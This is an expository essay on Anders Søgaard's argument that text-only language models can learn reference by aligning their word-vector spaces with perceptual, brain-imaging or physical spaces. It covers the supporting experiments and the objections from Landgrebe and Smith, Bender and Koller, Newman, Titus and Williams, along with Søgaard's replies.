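# Objections to Anders Søgaard's argument that language models understand language, and Søgaard's replies

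## What Søgaard argues and the experiments behind it

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing or upcoming words in large collections of text. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a network can know what words mean, especially when its inputs, outputs and training data are all text. Anders Søgaard, a researcher in language technology and philosophy at the University of Copenhagen, thinks a text-only model can learn what "lemon" refers to from many thousands of uses of the word, without any contact with lemons. He argues that the model's internal map of words has nearly the same shape as our map of the world, and that when two maps share a shape, one can work out which points on the first correspond to which points on the second.

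Søgaard made the case in two papers, published in 2022 and 2023, both written as replies. The first answered Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's *Making AI Meaningful Again* (2021), which criticized the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Landgrebe and Smith held that the numbers inside a Transformer record the forms and grammar of words but no meaning, and they preferred handwritten grammars that turn sentences into logical formulas. Søgaard answered their case for grammars more briefly than their claim about meaning. He argued that a Transformer can imitate any such grammar, so it can have whatever understanding the grammar has.

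The 2023 paper answered *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) by Bender and Koller (2020), who define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually something outside language. In their best-known scenario, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an undersea cable. An octopus that is good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, but the octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to and could not pick out either object by name if it saw them. When a bear chases A, who begs for a way to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

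Bender and Koller also describe a stricter case, which matters more for what follows. A model gets large amounts of English text and many photographs, with nothing connecting the two. Someone then shows it a photograph and asks how many of the dogs are jumping.

The octopus thought experiment draws on John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980. In Searle's scenario, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters and sends out answers that convince everyone outside that the writer understands Chinese. Searle concludes that the person understands no Chinese, and that a computer, which also only manipulates symbols, cannot understand a language by running a program.

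Søgaard begins with the philosopher Diego Marconi's distinction between inferential and referential semantics. Inferential semantics covers relations between expressions, such as synonymy and entailment. For example, "violet" is close in meaning to "purple", and whatever is purple is coloured. Referential semantics links expressions to things in the world, or to representations of them, and someone who has it can pick the lemon out of a fruit bowl. Many participants in the debate agree that text-only models learn inferential semantics, but they disagree about reference, and so about grounding, which is whatever connects a word or an internal state to the thing it is about. Søgaard accepts that understanding requires grounding, but denies that it requires awareness, social interaction or success in the Turing Test.

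### The argument of 2022

A language model represents each word by a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in BERT-Large, a Google model from 2018. These numbers can be treated as coordinates, which makes each word a point in a vector space where words used in similar ways are closer together. Two spaces are near-isomorphic when an approximate one-to-one match between their points preserves the relations among them. Aligning two spaces means finding a mapping that takes each point in one to its counterpart in the other. Supervision means known matching pairs, such as a word and its picture, that are used to learn the mapping.

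With those terms in place the argument is short:

1. The vector spaces of Transformer language models are near-isomorphic across languages, and often also to brain-imaging, perceptual and physical spaces.
2. Minimal supervision is enough to align two near-isomorphic spaces, and often no supervision is necessary.
3. So minimal supervision, and often none, is enough to align the vector spaces of Transformer language models.

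The conclusion does not mention the world, so Søgaard relies on an earlier assumption to connect the two. He assumes that words refer to points in some target space, whether of brain activity, perception or physical position. Grounding is then a mapping from the model's space into that target space. Both premises are also qualified by "often", so they may hold for different spaces. The argument works only if the spaces that resemble perception are among those that align without supervision, which the premises do not guarantee.

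Søgaard argues that statistics about text can reflect the structure of things outside text because words used together tend to name things that people encounter together. Someone who talks about a hiking trip will say "mountain", "trail" and "camping", so those words end up close together in the model, just as the things themselves are close together in our experience. If our mental organisation in turn mirrors the structure of the world, then the model's does as well, though some structure can be lost at each step if the matches are near-isomorphisms rather than exact ones. Søgaard cited evidence from brain imaging and from studies of direction words, colour words, which models arrange much as people perceive colours, and place names, which fall roughly where the places are on a map. A reviewer of the 2023 paper objected that such words already have a geometry and may be the easy cases.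 Søgaard called that an empirical matter and guessed that the rest of the vocabulary would not be very different.

Søgaard uses a thought experiment, the Color Radio, to make grounding without supervision plausible. An engineer fits an ordinary radio, tuned to a talk station, with a language model and a one-pixel camera. The talk and the camera signal are not synchronised, so the device never receives the word "yellow" together with something yellow. From the talk alone, the language model learns that "violet" and "purple" occur in very similar contexts while "yellow" and "turquoise" occur in slightly different ones, until its arrangement of colour words nearly matches the arrangement of colours in human perception. Søgaard says the device then has the inferential semantics of colour words, and that it can acquire reference by fitting the words to the camera's colours, unless the colour words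 happen to lie at equal distances on a sphere.

Three words are enough to see how this works. Let "violet" and "purple" lie 2 units apart, "purple" and "yellow" 7, and "violet" and "yellow" 8. The camera has registered three colours that nobody has named, with A and B 7 apart, B and C 2 apart, and A and C 8 apart. There are six ways to pair words with colours. For each pairing π, add up the gaps between word distances and colour distances:

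$$\text{mismatch}(\pi)=\sum_{i<j}\left|\,d_{\text{word}}(i,j)-d_{\text{colour}}(\pi(i),\pi(j))\,\right|$$

| violet | purple | yellow | mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | B | A | 0 |
| B | C | A | 2 |
| A | B | C | 10 |
| C | A | B | 12 |
| A | C | B | 12 |
| B | A | C | 12 |

Only one pairing fits exactly, and the device has found it without any labelled examples. But if the distances have any symmetry, more than one pairing fits. If all the distances in both spaces were 5, all six pairings would fit exactly and the device could not choose between them. If yellow were 7 from both violet and purple in both spaces, two pairings would fit, the correct one and one that swaps violet and purple.

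If the camera is slightly off and puts A and B 8 apart and A and C 7 apart, the wrong pairing in the second row fits perfectly and the right one does not. Near-isomorphism allows errors of that size, and they will affect near-synonyms first. A bigger vocabulary helps, because each word has to fit all the others at once, but it also makes the search much harder, since ten words already allow 3,628,800 pairings.

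### Pictures and brain scans

The 2023 paper went beyond colours to a large vocabulary. Søgaard took BERT-Large, a language model trained on some 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, and ResNet152, an image classifier, and used "a few randomly selected image-word pairs" to compute a linear map from image vectors to word vectors. He then tested the map on other pairs, checking, for example, whether it placed the vector for pictures of a lemon near the vector for "lemon" among 79,059 candidate words. He reported a precision at 100 (P@100) of 0.68, meaning that the correct word was among the 100 nearest candidates for 68% of test items. Random guessing would give about 0.001. Larger language models did better, and Søgaard inferred that language and vision models may eventually converge entirely.

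A longer study of the same question, by Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, had Søgaard among its authors and covered fourteen language models and fourteen vision models. It used Procrustes analysis, which looks for the rotation or reflection R that brings the image vectors A closest to their paired word vectors B:

$$\Omega=\arg\min_{R}\lVert RA-B\rVert_F \quad\text{subject to}\quad R^{\top}R=I$$

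The constraint matters because a map of this kind preserves all distances, so it cannot bend one space to fit the other. As a check, Li and colleagues shuffled the words of one language model and tried to align the result with the original, and P@100 fell to about 0.1%. Their best real pairing, ResNet152 with the language model OPT-30B, reached 64.1%. The right word was among the ten nearest for about a third of the images, and was the nearest for about one in twenty. For BERT-Large with ResNet152, they found between 43% and 51%, depending on how varied a concept's pictures were, well short of Søgaard's 0.68. They left out the thousand categories on which the vision models were trained, which may explain some of the gap.

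Finding the right word among the 100 nearest is a lenient test. Li and colleagues say that a neighbourhood of that size corresponds roughly to a coarse semantic class, and one of their examples is looser than that. The words nearest to pictures of a royal palm include "coconut palm" and "palm tree", but also "palazzo", "paladins" and "palaeography", which share only their first letters with "palm". Results were worst for common words. For OPT-30B and ResNet152, P@100 was 24.7% for names in the 10,000 most frequent words and 64.0% for names outside the top 100,000. It was 25.4% for words with four or more meanings and 57.2% for words with one. However, a map built from nouns alone also worked for verbs and adjectives, at well above chance, so the result is not limited to pictures of objects.

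*Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2023), which Søgaard also co-wrote, used brain scans of eight people who had taken in text from *Harry Potter* and 19 who had listened to stories. Functional MRI tracks blood flow and is too slow to isolate single words, so the researchers combined the scans around each word into one vector. They then mapped these brain vectors onto word vectors separately for each participant, learning the map from about 950 data points. The best models reached a P@10 of up to about 25%. Chance was 0.77% for *Harry Potter* (1,291 distinct words) and 2.62% for the stories (381 words). FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, reached 6.43% and 5.62%, respectively.

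The large models beat fastText about fourfold, which shows that better language models resemble brains more closely. But fastText also learned only from text, and its eightfold lead over chance on *Harry Potter* already supports Søgaard's first premise. It is harder to say how close the resemblance must be, since three words in four still have no correct match among the ten nearest neighbours. Li and colleagues also use the result against Newman's objection that structural similarity is too easy to find.

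### With pairs and without

Neither experiment grounded anything without supervision. Søgaard says his comparison of BERT and ResNet demonstrates that "unsupervised grounding" is possible, but he builds the map from image-word pairs. Earlier in the same paper, he is more careful, promising evidence for grounding with weak supervision and only "good reasons to think" that none would be needed. In the longer image study, Li and colleagues tried three unsupervised algorithms on words and images, and all three failed. When started close to the supervised answer, the algorithms recovered it up to a point, so Li and colleagues suspect that enough random restarts would eventually succeed.

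The pairs play a different part in each premise. For the first, they test whether the two spaces are similar in shape. A rotation fitted on some words and tested on others will succeed only if they are, wherever the pairs came from. For the second premise, the pairs themselves are in dispute, because somebody who already knew what each word refers to had to match it with its picture. Li and colleagues got well above chance with as few as 297 pairs. It is remarkable that so few are enough to help match other words with their pictures, but they still supply some information about reference. Bender and Koller's photograph scenario allows no connection between text and pictures, so Li and colleagues set themselves an easier task when they write that "very weakly supervised" alignment would already defeat it.

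The vision model ResNet152 also had some supervision, since it learned by sorting photographs into categories that people had chosen. Li and colleagues presume that this helped it. They consider MAE the better test because it learns by filling in missing patches of pictures and needs no labels. With OPT-30B, MAE scored around 55%, lower than ResNet152 but far above the baselines.

What unsupervised evidence Søgaard had came mainly from matching languages with each other, and Søgaard knew its weaknesses better than most. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested a method in which one network learns to rotate English word vectors until a second network can no longer tell them from, say, Spanish ones. They compared it with a map that starts from words with the same spelling in both languages, a cheap form of supervision. The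 figures are P@1, in per cent:

| From English to | No supervision | Identically spelled words |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.89 | 82.62 |
| Polish | 46.83 | 52.63 |
| Hungarian | 45.06 | 46.56 |
| Turkish | 32.71 | 39.22 |
| Finnish | 0.09 | 28.01 |
| Greek | 0.07 | 42.96 |
| Estonian | 0.00 | 31.45 |

The right-hand column of the Greek row shows that a usable map between English and Greek existed, but the unsupervised search failed to find it. Even for English and Spanish, scores fell to about zero when the two sets of vectors came from different kinds of text (parliamentary debates and medical documents, for instance) or from different training algorithms. Søgaard and colleagues concluded that such spaces are "far from isomorphic". These results are an odd foundation for a premise about words and pictures, which differ in data, algorithm and medium. By 2023, however, Søgaard could cite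 unsupervised dictionaries with more than 85% precision.

The technique has since become much stronger, at least between text models. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, which translates the vectors of one text model into those of another. It trains on two separate sets of a million short texts and never sees the same text in both spaces. The training rewards translations that look like genuine vectors of the target model, that preserve distances, and that return to their starting point when translated back. For texts of the kind it had trained on, the correct vector was the nearest of 8,192 candidates to the translation between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. Differences in architecture and training data therefore no longer rule out a blind match. The technique is still sensitive to subject matter,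 and for one pair of models the score fell from 84% to 1% when the texts were patient records. Training was also unstable enough that Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Their hypothesis covers only networks with the same training objective and the same medium, so it does not extend to matching text models with image models.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) ran the direct test for words and pictures in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*. Their method applies the colour example on a larger scale. It takes the distances within each space and searches for the pairing with the least mismatch. With ten categories, the best vision model matched up to 80% correctly on one image collection and 100% on another, where chance is 10%. Those runs averaged the pictures in each category, so somebody had already sorted them. When an algorithm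 did the sorting instead, the resulting classifier still got 51.1% of images right. That classifier is the closest thing so far to a working Color Radio.

Matching words to pictures gets harder with more categories. Schnaus and colleagues got good matches with up to about 40 categories, using subsets they had picked because the distances between words agreed with the distances between pictures. Picking such subsets requires knowing the correct pairing already. Their answer to whether arbitrary vectors can be matched is "Not with existing models yet". Some concepts, such as freedom of speech, hardly occur in pictures, and symmetries leave some matches ambiguous. The search also becomes impractical, because the work it requires grows with the fifth power of the number of items. Going from 40 items to Søgaard's 79,059 would multiply that work by about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

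Other recent studies examine only how similar the spaces are. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that separately trained vision and language models converge on similar representations of meaning, which track human judgments. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares 58 models across three media and finds that the convergence runs toward language. Both findings support the first premise.

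*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports results unfavourable to Søgaard. It re-examines a much-cited 2024 finding that image and text models agreed about which items are neighbours in a set of 1,024 captioned pictures. With so few items, two models can agree because the set contains no closer match. In a larger set, the vision model pairs a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model pairs its caption with another car of the same make. The ten nearest neighbours overlapped by 0.135 on the small set and by 0.008 with 15 million items, while pairs of models in the same medium stayed about as similar as before. Koepke and colleagues also find that the benefit of stronger language models levels off, which counts against Søgaard's expectation of complete convergence. They think images and text share coarse categories but little fine structure.

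That would fit the image study's results rather well, since 64 per cent within a hundred words, a third within ten and one in twenty exactly right is about what one would expect of two spaces that agree on kinds of things but disagree within each kind. This may not fully explain the results, because Koepke and colleagues compare single pictures with single captions, whereas Li and colleagues average many pictures and many sentences into one vector per concept. Averaging could well remove the disagreement over poses and makes of car, and leave something closer to what the word "car" refers to.

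## The objection that text has no meaning without a speaker

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, reject Søgaard's argument on grounds that don't depend on any alignment experiment, because they think stored text contains no meaning for a model to learn. Their short response to his 2022 paper appears to be the only paper devoted entirely to opposing him. It may never have been published in a journal. Landgrebe and Smith say that Søgaard's article appeared "in this journal", so they evidently meant theirs for *Synthese* too, but neither the July 2023 preprint nor a version dated February 2024 gives publication details.

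### Syntax under another name

Landgrebe and Smith argue that someone who says the kettle is hot intends to tell somebody something about a kettle, and arranges the words accordingly. Once the sentence is written down, they say, it loses its immediate connection to that intention, and only a trace survives in the syntactic connections between the words. Human readers can recover the meaning by interpreting the trace, but a language model only calculates how probable each symbol is, given the others. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that what Søgaard calls the model's inferential semantics is syntax with a new name. They compare the renaming to defining flying as moving in the air, then jumping up and down and claiming to fly.

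They also reject the distinction between inferential and referential semantics. They argue that words are related in meaning because people use them to talk about reality, so inferential semantics depends on referential semantics for people, and a machine cannot have it separately. They recognise the logician's semantics, which interprets formulas in mathematical structures, and accept that computers can handle it, but they add that nobody thinks a theorem-proving program understands its formulas.

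How much this proves depends on what "syntax" covers. Landgrebe and Smith grant that a model can encode synonymy, family relationships and groups of words such as tree species. Søgaard means little more than that by inferential semantics, so the two sides disagree less about what models learn than about what to call it. If syntax includes the fact that "violet" is close to "purple", it is not obvious that syntax cannot lead to reference. Søgaard claims that the trace keeps enough structure for someone to work out what the words refer to. Landgrebe and Smith never discuss near-isomorphism or the alignment experiments, so they do not challenge either of his premises.

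They would probably answer that aligning two sets of numbers produces more numbers, which mean something only to the people who read them. They follow Searle in holding that meaning in a machine depends on an observer. Searle pointed out that the molecules in an office wall might happen to share the structure of a computer program, and nobody thinks the wall means anything. In the 2023 paper, Søgaard cites the philosopher John Haugeland's reply that a program's operations, unlike the molecules, are reproducible and can be retrieved systematically. This reply distinguishes programs from walls but doesn't by itself show that programs have meaning.

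Søgaard also noticed that the timing of live messages carries information that stored text lacks. The person in Searle's room could learn the Chinese for "morning" from a phrase that arrives only in the morning, and the octopus could learn "storm" from when people send the word. Timing doesn't help a model that learns from undated text on a hard drive, which is the case Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

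Søgaard argued in 2022 that a model with only grammar could not tell "I just ate an apple" from "I never painted a lion", and so would have to guess at topics and translations. Landgrebe and Smith reply that classifying and translating texts are ordinary statistical tasks, which a model learns by reducing its errors, and that neither requires semantics. But how the model learns doesn't settle what it has learned. Bender and Koller admit that their thesis would seem to be in trouble if models trained without parallel texts translated as well as supervised ones, but then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. If every task a machine masters is then said to need no understanding, no performance could count against the objection.

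Landgrebe and Smith's last objection is to the Color Radio, the device that matches colour words to camera signals. Søgaard writes that the radio "wants nothing more than to learn the meaning of color terms". They take this to mean that the radio has a will, and therefore consciousness. In a 2022 book, they argue that no machine can have either because nobody can model will or consciousness mathematically. Søgaard's wording was careless, but his argument doesn't depend on it. The search for the pairing with the least mismatch works just as well without desires, and the classifier that Schnaus and colleagues built has none. But the wording does hide the fact that somebody has to fit the camera and start the search, since a text-only model does neither.

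Søgaard's argument about handwritten grammars does not depend on alignment. Landgrebe and Smith recommended grammars that tag parts of speech, then apply rules and a store of world knowledge. Suppose that one such grammar understands language. Transformers can in principle compute anything that a computer can, so some Transformer computes the same function as the grammar and therefore understands language too. Søgaard adds that researchers have found similar processing steps inside ordinary language models, and that one could train a Transformer to imitate the grammar until the two were functionally indistinguishable.

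The argument proves that a suitable Transformer exists, but not that training on text would find it. It also assumes that understanding depends only on the function a system computes, which Searle denies. Still, it is a problem for anyone who thinks that grammars can understand and Transformers cannot. Landgrebe and Smith (2023) avoid this problem by declaring that machines will never understand anything. Their position is consistent, but it means that they can no longer prefer grammars on the ground that grammars understand.

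### Awareness, company and the Turing Test

Bender and Koller also define understanding in terms of the speaker: to understand an expression is to work out what someone intends by it. Søgaard interprets their paper as requiring that a model be aware of communicative intent, interact socially and pass the Turing Test.

Søgaard quotes Bender and Koller as writing that "understanding depends on" the ability to be aware of what another person is attending to. The quoted words are not in the sentence he cites, which is about acquiring a language and about communication in general. He sees that "aware" could mean just having a model of the other person's attention, in which case Bender and Koller require only grounding, but he decides that they mean consciousness. The milder reading fits the passage better, because the examples around it are of babies who follow an adult's gaze. His reply therefore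 works mainly against Searle and against Landgrebe and Smith, who do bring in consciousness.

Søgaard takes that reply from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who accused Searle of confusing understanding with awareness of understanding. People drive to work lost in thought and remember nothing of the traffic lights. In experiments on subliminal priming, people who see a word without consciously noticing it recognise related words faster and more accurately. In 2022 Søgaard treated unconscious understanding as an established observation. By 2023 he called it an empirical question and cited contrary findings by Rabagliati and colleagues (2018), but he still concluded that understanding does not require awareness.

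Even if the priming results hold up, they come from people who are conscious most of the time and who learned their words while conscious. Perhaps someone can understand a word without being aware of it at that moment, but that is weak evidence that a system that has never been aware of anything can understand words. A reviewer raised a related worry, that brief unconscious successes do not amount to a conversation. Søgaard replied that people hold long conversations in their sleep. However, in his example a sleeper tells someone called Larry to fetch a camera and gets no answer, so it does not show a conversation.

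The claim that learning a language requires social interaction rests on studies of children. Bender and Koller report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German, and that infants learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from a live speaker but not from television or radio. Søgaard replies that a language needs a community to emerge, but an individual can learn it alone. He points out that adults learn from print and video, and cites studies in which young children learned from television. He explains the Mandarin result by saying that infants pay more attention to people than to objects, and that company helps with all kinds of learning.

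This probably defeats the claim that interaction is strictly necessary, but it gives less support to the case for text-only models. Television pairs words with pictures, a kind of supervision these models lack, and adults who learn from books already have a first language. Søgaard also suggests that a model could learn from recorded dialogue by predicting one speaker's words, and doubts that this differs in kind from taking part. It differs in at least one way, because a participant can say something, see how the other person reacts and revise a guess about what they meant, whereas a transcript stays the same whatever the model predicts. Bender and Koller say that the octopus fails because it cannot test its guesses about intent.

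In the Turing Test, a machhas to pass for a human in written conversation. Søgaard reads Bender and Koller as saying that a machine must pass this test to count as understanding language. But they set aside the question of what passing would prove, and predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test. Their examples are the coconut catapult and the bear. Søgaard objects that these examples test experience rather than knowledge of English, because many English speakers couldn't design a catapult either. A model with memories stretching over 500 years would immediately be recognized as a machine, but it might still understand every word.

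He also thinks that models can pass these tests. Bender and Koller had tried the bear prompt on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Søgaard tested BERT with orcs, and it suggested running, hiding, or fighting them with a sword, spear or bow. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about both bears and catapults. Their answers are a less clean test of Bender and Koller's thesis than they seem, since many chatbots have learned from pictures and human feedback as well as text.

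Neither Bender nor Koller seems to have answered Søgaard in print. According to Søgaard, Koller qualified the Turing Test claim in an interview with Hershcovich and Donatelli (2021), *Climbing the Hill of Computational Semantics*, but the interview went online in April 2021, before either of Søgaard's papers. As a new example, Koller said that GPT-3, a later OpenAI model, had named the New York Yankees as winners of the 2022 World Series, which had not yet been played. Søgaard counters that even GPT-2 could place 1900 in the past and 2022 in the future.

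### The argument from memory

Søgaard does not seem to have answered Landgrebe and Smith's response either. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) disputes the view that models have syntax but no semantics, but he cites only the 2021 article from their work. His new argument is about memory. A model trains by filling in missing words, for example at the end of "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou". Someone who knows Shakespeare's sonnets by heart will write "viewest", and a model that had memorised all its training text could fill in every missing word in it without understanding any of it. But models can store only a small fraction of that text and have to guess the rest. Søgaard says that guessing well requires a world model, by which he means a broad graph of concepts whose relations people can partly interpret. For example, to infer that someone who bought a car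 bought a vehicle, a model must in some form represent cars as vehicles.

Bender and Koller use almost the same premise to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that because people always find new things to say, an octopus that doesn't understand meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies, and so will eventually fail. Søgaard sees models succeeding with limited memory and concludes that they have something better than memory. So far the evidence supports him, since models cope well with vast numbers of sentences that nobody had written before.

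The weak step is from guessing to a world model. Søgaard remarks elsewhere in the paper that a model might learn only that capital letters often follow full stops. This is also a generalisation, but it involves no understanding. The many statistical regularities in text range from ones about full stops to ones about vehicles, and the argument doesn't establish at what point they amount to semantics. Søgaard concedes that a model that separates verbs from nouns may look very much like one that separates processes from things.

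Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, builds an objection on this gap without mentioning Søgaard. Titus holds that a system has semantic understanding only if the meanings of its internal states help to causally explain what it does. For current models, Titus prefers the explanation that they respond only to statistics about which words occur together. On this explanation, their output looks meaningful because people arrange words meaningfully.

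In a well-known psychology experiment, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. They tend to judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Word vectors give the same wrong answer. Titus says that this requires no grasp of what a feminist is, because descriptions like Linda's tend to occur near the word "feminist". Titus accepts that the vectors carry information about meaning, but denies that we have good evidence that the meaning helps produce the output. Experiments that alter a model's internal states could in principle supply that evidence.

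Søgaard names Titus once, among people who say that models lack semantics. He suspects they mean that models have only inferential semantics, since it would be odd to deny any semantics to systems so good at synonymy and entailment. This charitable reading may fit Landgrebe and Smith, who accept that models handle synonymy but object to calling this semantics. It doesn't fit Titus, who asks what causes the good performance, and the memory argument doesn't settle that question.

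### From semantics to understanding

In 2025, Søgaard defined semantic understanding as the comprehension of texts "in their linguistic context, but not in their extralinguistic context". This definition leaves out the speaker, and so avoids most of the objection. Bender and Koller distinguish what someone intends by an expression on a particular occasion from its standing meaning, which stays constant across uses. One of their examples is a photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon". The listener cannot work out from the standing meaning of "Napoleon" alone that the photographer wants a hand inside the coat. In 2023, Søgaard had already restricted his argument to the standing meanings of words. Bender and Koller think those cannot be learned from text alone either, so he has answered that part of their case. He has not answered the part about speakers' intentions, because his definition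 excludes them.

Søgaard comes closest to replying in a footnote about followers of Paul Grice, the philosopher who explained meaning through speakers' intentions. They might require a model to check its world model with other language users, and Søgaard asks what "this extra baggage buys us". The Napoleon example suggests that this requirement gives us an account of how listeners understand people who mean something other than what their words ordinarily mean.

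Landgrebe and Smith also accuse Søgaard of assuming that semantics implies understanding. He does treat the two as nearly the same. When he presents the philosopher Nicholas Shea's sufficient condition for "having content", he adds in brackets that this means exhibiting semantic understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a post on their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem*, agree with Søgaard about content, arguing that a model's internal states can be about things in the world. But they deny that having such states entails understanding language, or having a mind at all. Their post does not mention Søgaard.

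Søgaard has two ways of closing this gap. First, he says that a world model has to cover a sizeable part of our everyday concepts, so a water clock does not understand time. Second, in 2022 he drew a comparison with a 14-year-old who can point to what Italian nouns refer to, translate Italian and summarise documents, but who makes mistakes with the Italian for "most of" when the groups are large. We would say that this child speaks Italian, and Søgaard asks why we should not say the same of a model with the same skills. Titus's paper contains a good answer. We credit other people with understanding partly because their brains and behaviour resemble our own, and partly because each of us knows from our own experience what understanding is like. We can take all of that for granted with the child, but our only evidence about a model is its performance and whatever we can find out about how it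 produces that performance.

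## The objection that similar structure is not reference

Even if a model arranges its words in nearly the same way as the things they name, the vector for "dog" has nothing in common with dogs. As Søgaard stresses, only the pattern of distances among many vectors resembles a pattern outside the text. Critics doubt that this resemblance is enough to make a word refer to anything.

Eichholtz (2023), in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, raised this doubt against Søgaard by name, arguing that structural resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and that the methods for aligning words with pictures introduce "semantic contamination" into the system. The phrase fits the known image-word pairs well, since somebody who understood the words had to choose them. Søgaard's argument about text-only models needs resemblance to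 be sufficient for reference, or close to it. He doesn't need it to be necessary, and by 2025 he held that proper names get their reference more naturally from the way speakers pass them on.

### A match that always exists

The mathematician Max Newman published the classic form of the objection in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that this would be almost no knowledge, because relations with a given structure can be found among any large enough set of things.

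Take the three colour words from the Color Radio example and any three objects, and pair "violet" with a teapot, "purple" with the Moon and "yellow" with a left shoe. Then define a new "distance" between the objects by copying it from the words, where *f*(*i*) is the object paired with word *i*:

$$d^{*}(f(i),f(j)) = d_{\text{word}}(i,j)$$

The teapot is now 2 units from the Moon, just as "violet" is from "purple", and the shoe is 7 from the Moon and 8 from the teapot. The match is perfect, and any other pairing or any other three objects would have matched just as well. The same method works for a whole vocabulary. So if someone claims only that some relation among things in the world matches the model's word space, we learn only that the world contains enough things to pair with the words.

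Coelho Mollo and Millière applied this objection to language models in the 2023 preprint of their paper. They accept that the correspondences exist, citing evidence that includes the image study and an earlier study of colour words, both of which Søgaard co-wrote. But they say that inferring reference from a correspondence requires the further assumption that a mapping is sufficient for reference, and that philosophers have long known this to be false because such mappings are "trivial to find". They make a possible exception for words like "and" and "but", whose meaning may consist entirely in their relations to other expressions. They cite Søgaard's 2022 paper only in brackets after the warning about triviality, along with two papers by other researchers. They never discuss his argument, and it isn't clear whether they think he makes the mistake or warns against it.

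Søgaard and his co-authors replied in the brain-imaging study of 2023, where Li and colleagues quote that passage. They say that Newman's objection works only against someone who claims that *some* matching relation exists. They themselves compare two particular relations, the nearest-neighbour graph of the word vectors and the nearest-neighbour graph of the brain scans. (A nearest-neighbour graph links each item to the items closest to it.)

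The colour example shows why this is a good reply. The camera measured the distances among its three colours before anyone compared them with words, and only one of the six pairings fitted. If it had registered three colours all 5 units apart, every pairing would have had a mismatch of 8 and none would have fitted. When both relations are fixed in advance, the match can fail, so we learn something when it succeeds. In the image study, alignment did fail when the researchers shuffled the words.

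Li and colleagues also say that the two graphs are the same relation, which was the remedy Newman himself suggested. That seems to overstate their similarity, since the graphs are calculated the same way, but one compares activity in an artificial network and the other compares smoothed measurements of blood flow. The reply doesn't depend on this claim, though.

In a 2025 footnote, Søgaard gave further but weaker reasons for dismissing Newman. He says the distance measure in the model is fixed, because it is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. But the word distances were also fixed in the teapot example, and only the distances among the objects were invented. Answering Newman therefore requires fixing the relation among the objects too, as Søgaard's 2023 reply did.

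He also says that the match is at best a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves relations but may map several elements to the same one, as "sofa" and "couch" might both map to one kind of furniture. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, also prefers to speak of homomorphisms, for the sensible reason that a system may represent one thing twice. But this doesn't answer Newman's objection, because every isomorphism is also a homomorphism, so if isomorphisms are trivially easy to find, homomorphisms are at least as easy to find.

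Finally, Søgaard points out that the relations in a world model, as he defines it, are interpretable, which rules out the invented distances between teapots and moons. But the relations are interpretable to people, and Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's states can be about something regardless of who interprets them.

Newman's objection fails against the experiments because the matches they report are not trivial. But a match can be informative without being reference. The readings of two thermometers in the same room rise and fall together, though neither thermometer refers to the other. Resemblance is also symmetric, while reference is not. If colour words resemble colours in structure, then colours resemble colour words, but the colour purple does not refer to the word "purple". Søgaard lists this asymmetry among the standard objections to structural accounts, then moves on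 to a different objection, about whether the system uses the match.

### A match that the model uses

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, develops that objection in detail in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). Williams cites Søgaard's 2022 and 2023 papers as cases where researchers ascribe content to models on the basis of structural correspondences. Williams assumes for the sake of argument that structural correspondence can ground representation, and agrees that text-only models might represent the world in this way. But Williams argues that the system has to exploit the correspondence, and that the correspondence has to help explain why the system succeeds at some task.

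The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region in which each "place cell" is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together, so the pattern of joint firing mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain can run this network "offline" and use the links between cells to find the shortest way to a goal. If the links didn't match the layout, the rat would take wrong turns.

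Williams separates two questions about any such case. The first, causal sensitivity, is whether the system's own processing responds to the internal relations. Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour, and their shades happen to mirror something in the environment. The shades represent nothing, because nothing in the brain reacts to them. The second, success relevance, is whether the system does better at its tasks when the internal relations match the external ones more closely. Distances in a frog's neural activity might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to the neural distances, their match with the asteroids doesn't help to explain how the frog catches flies.

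For language models, a more serious rival explanation than coincidence is that a model's colour words may mirror the colours only because both mirror the statistics of how people use words like "turquoise" and "navy". The match with the text would then explain the model's success, and the match with the colours would be a by-product. Søgaard's explanation of why the method works makes this rival hard to dismiss, since he also thinks that the structure of the world reaches the model through the statistics of text.

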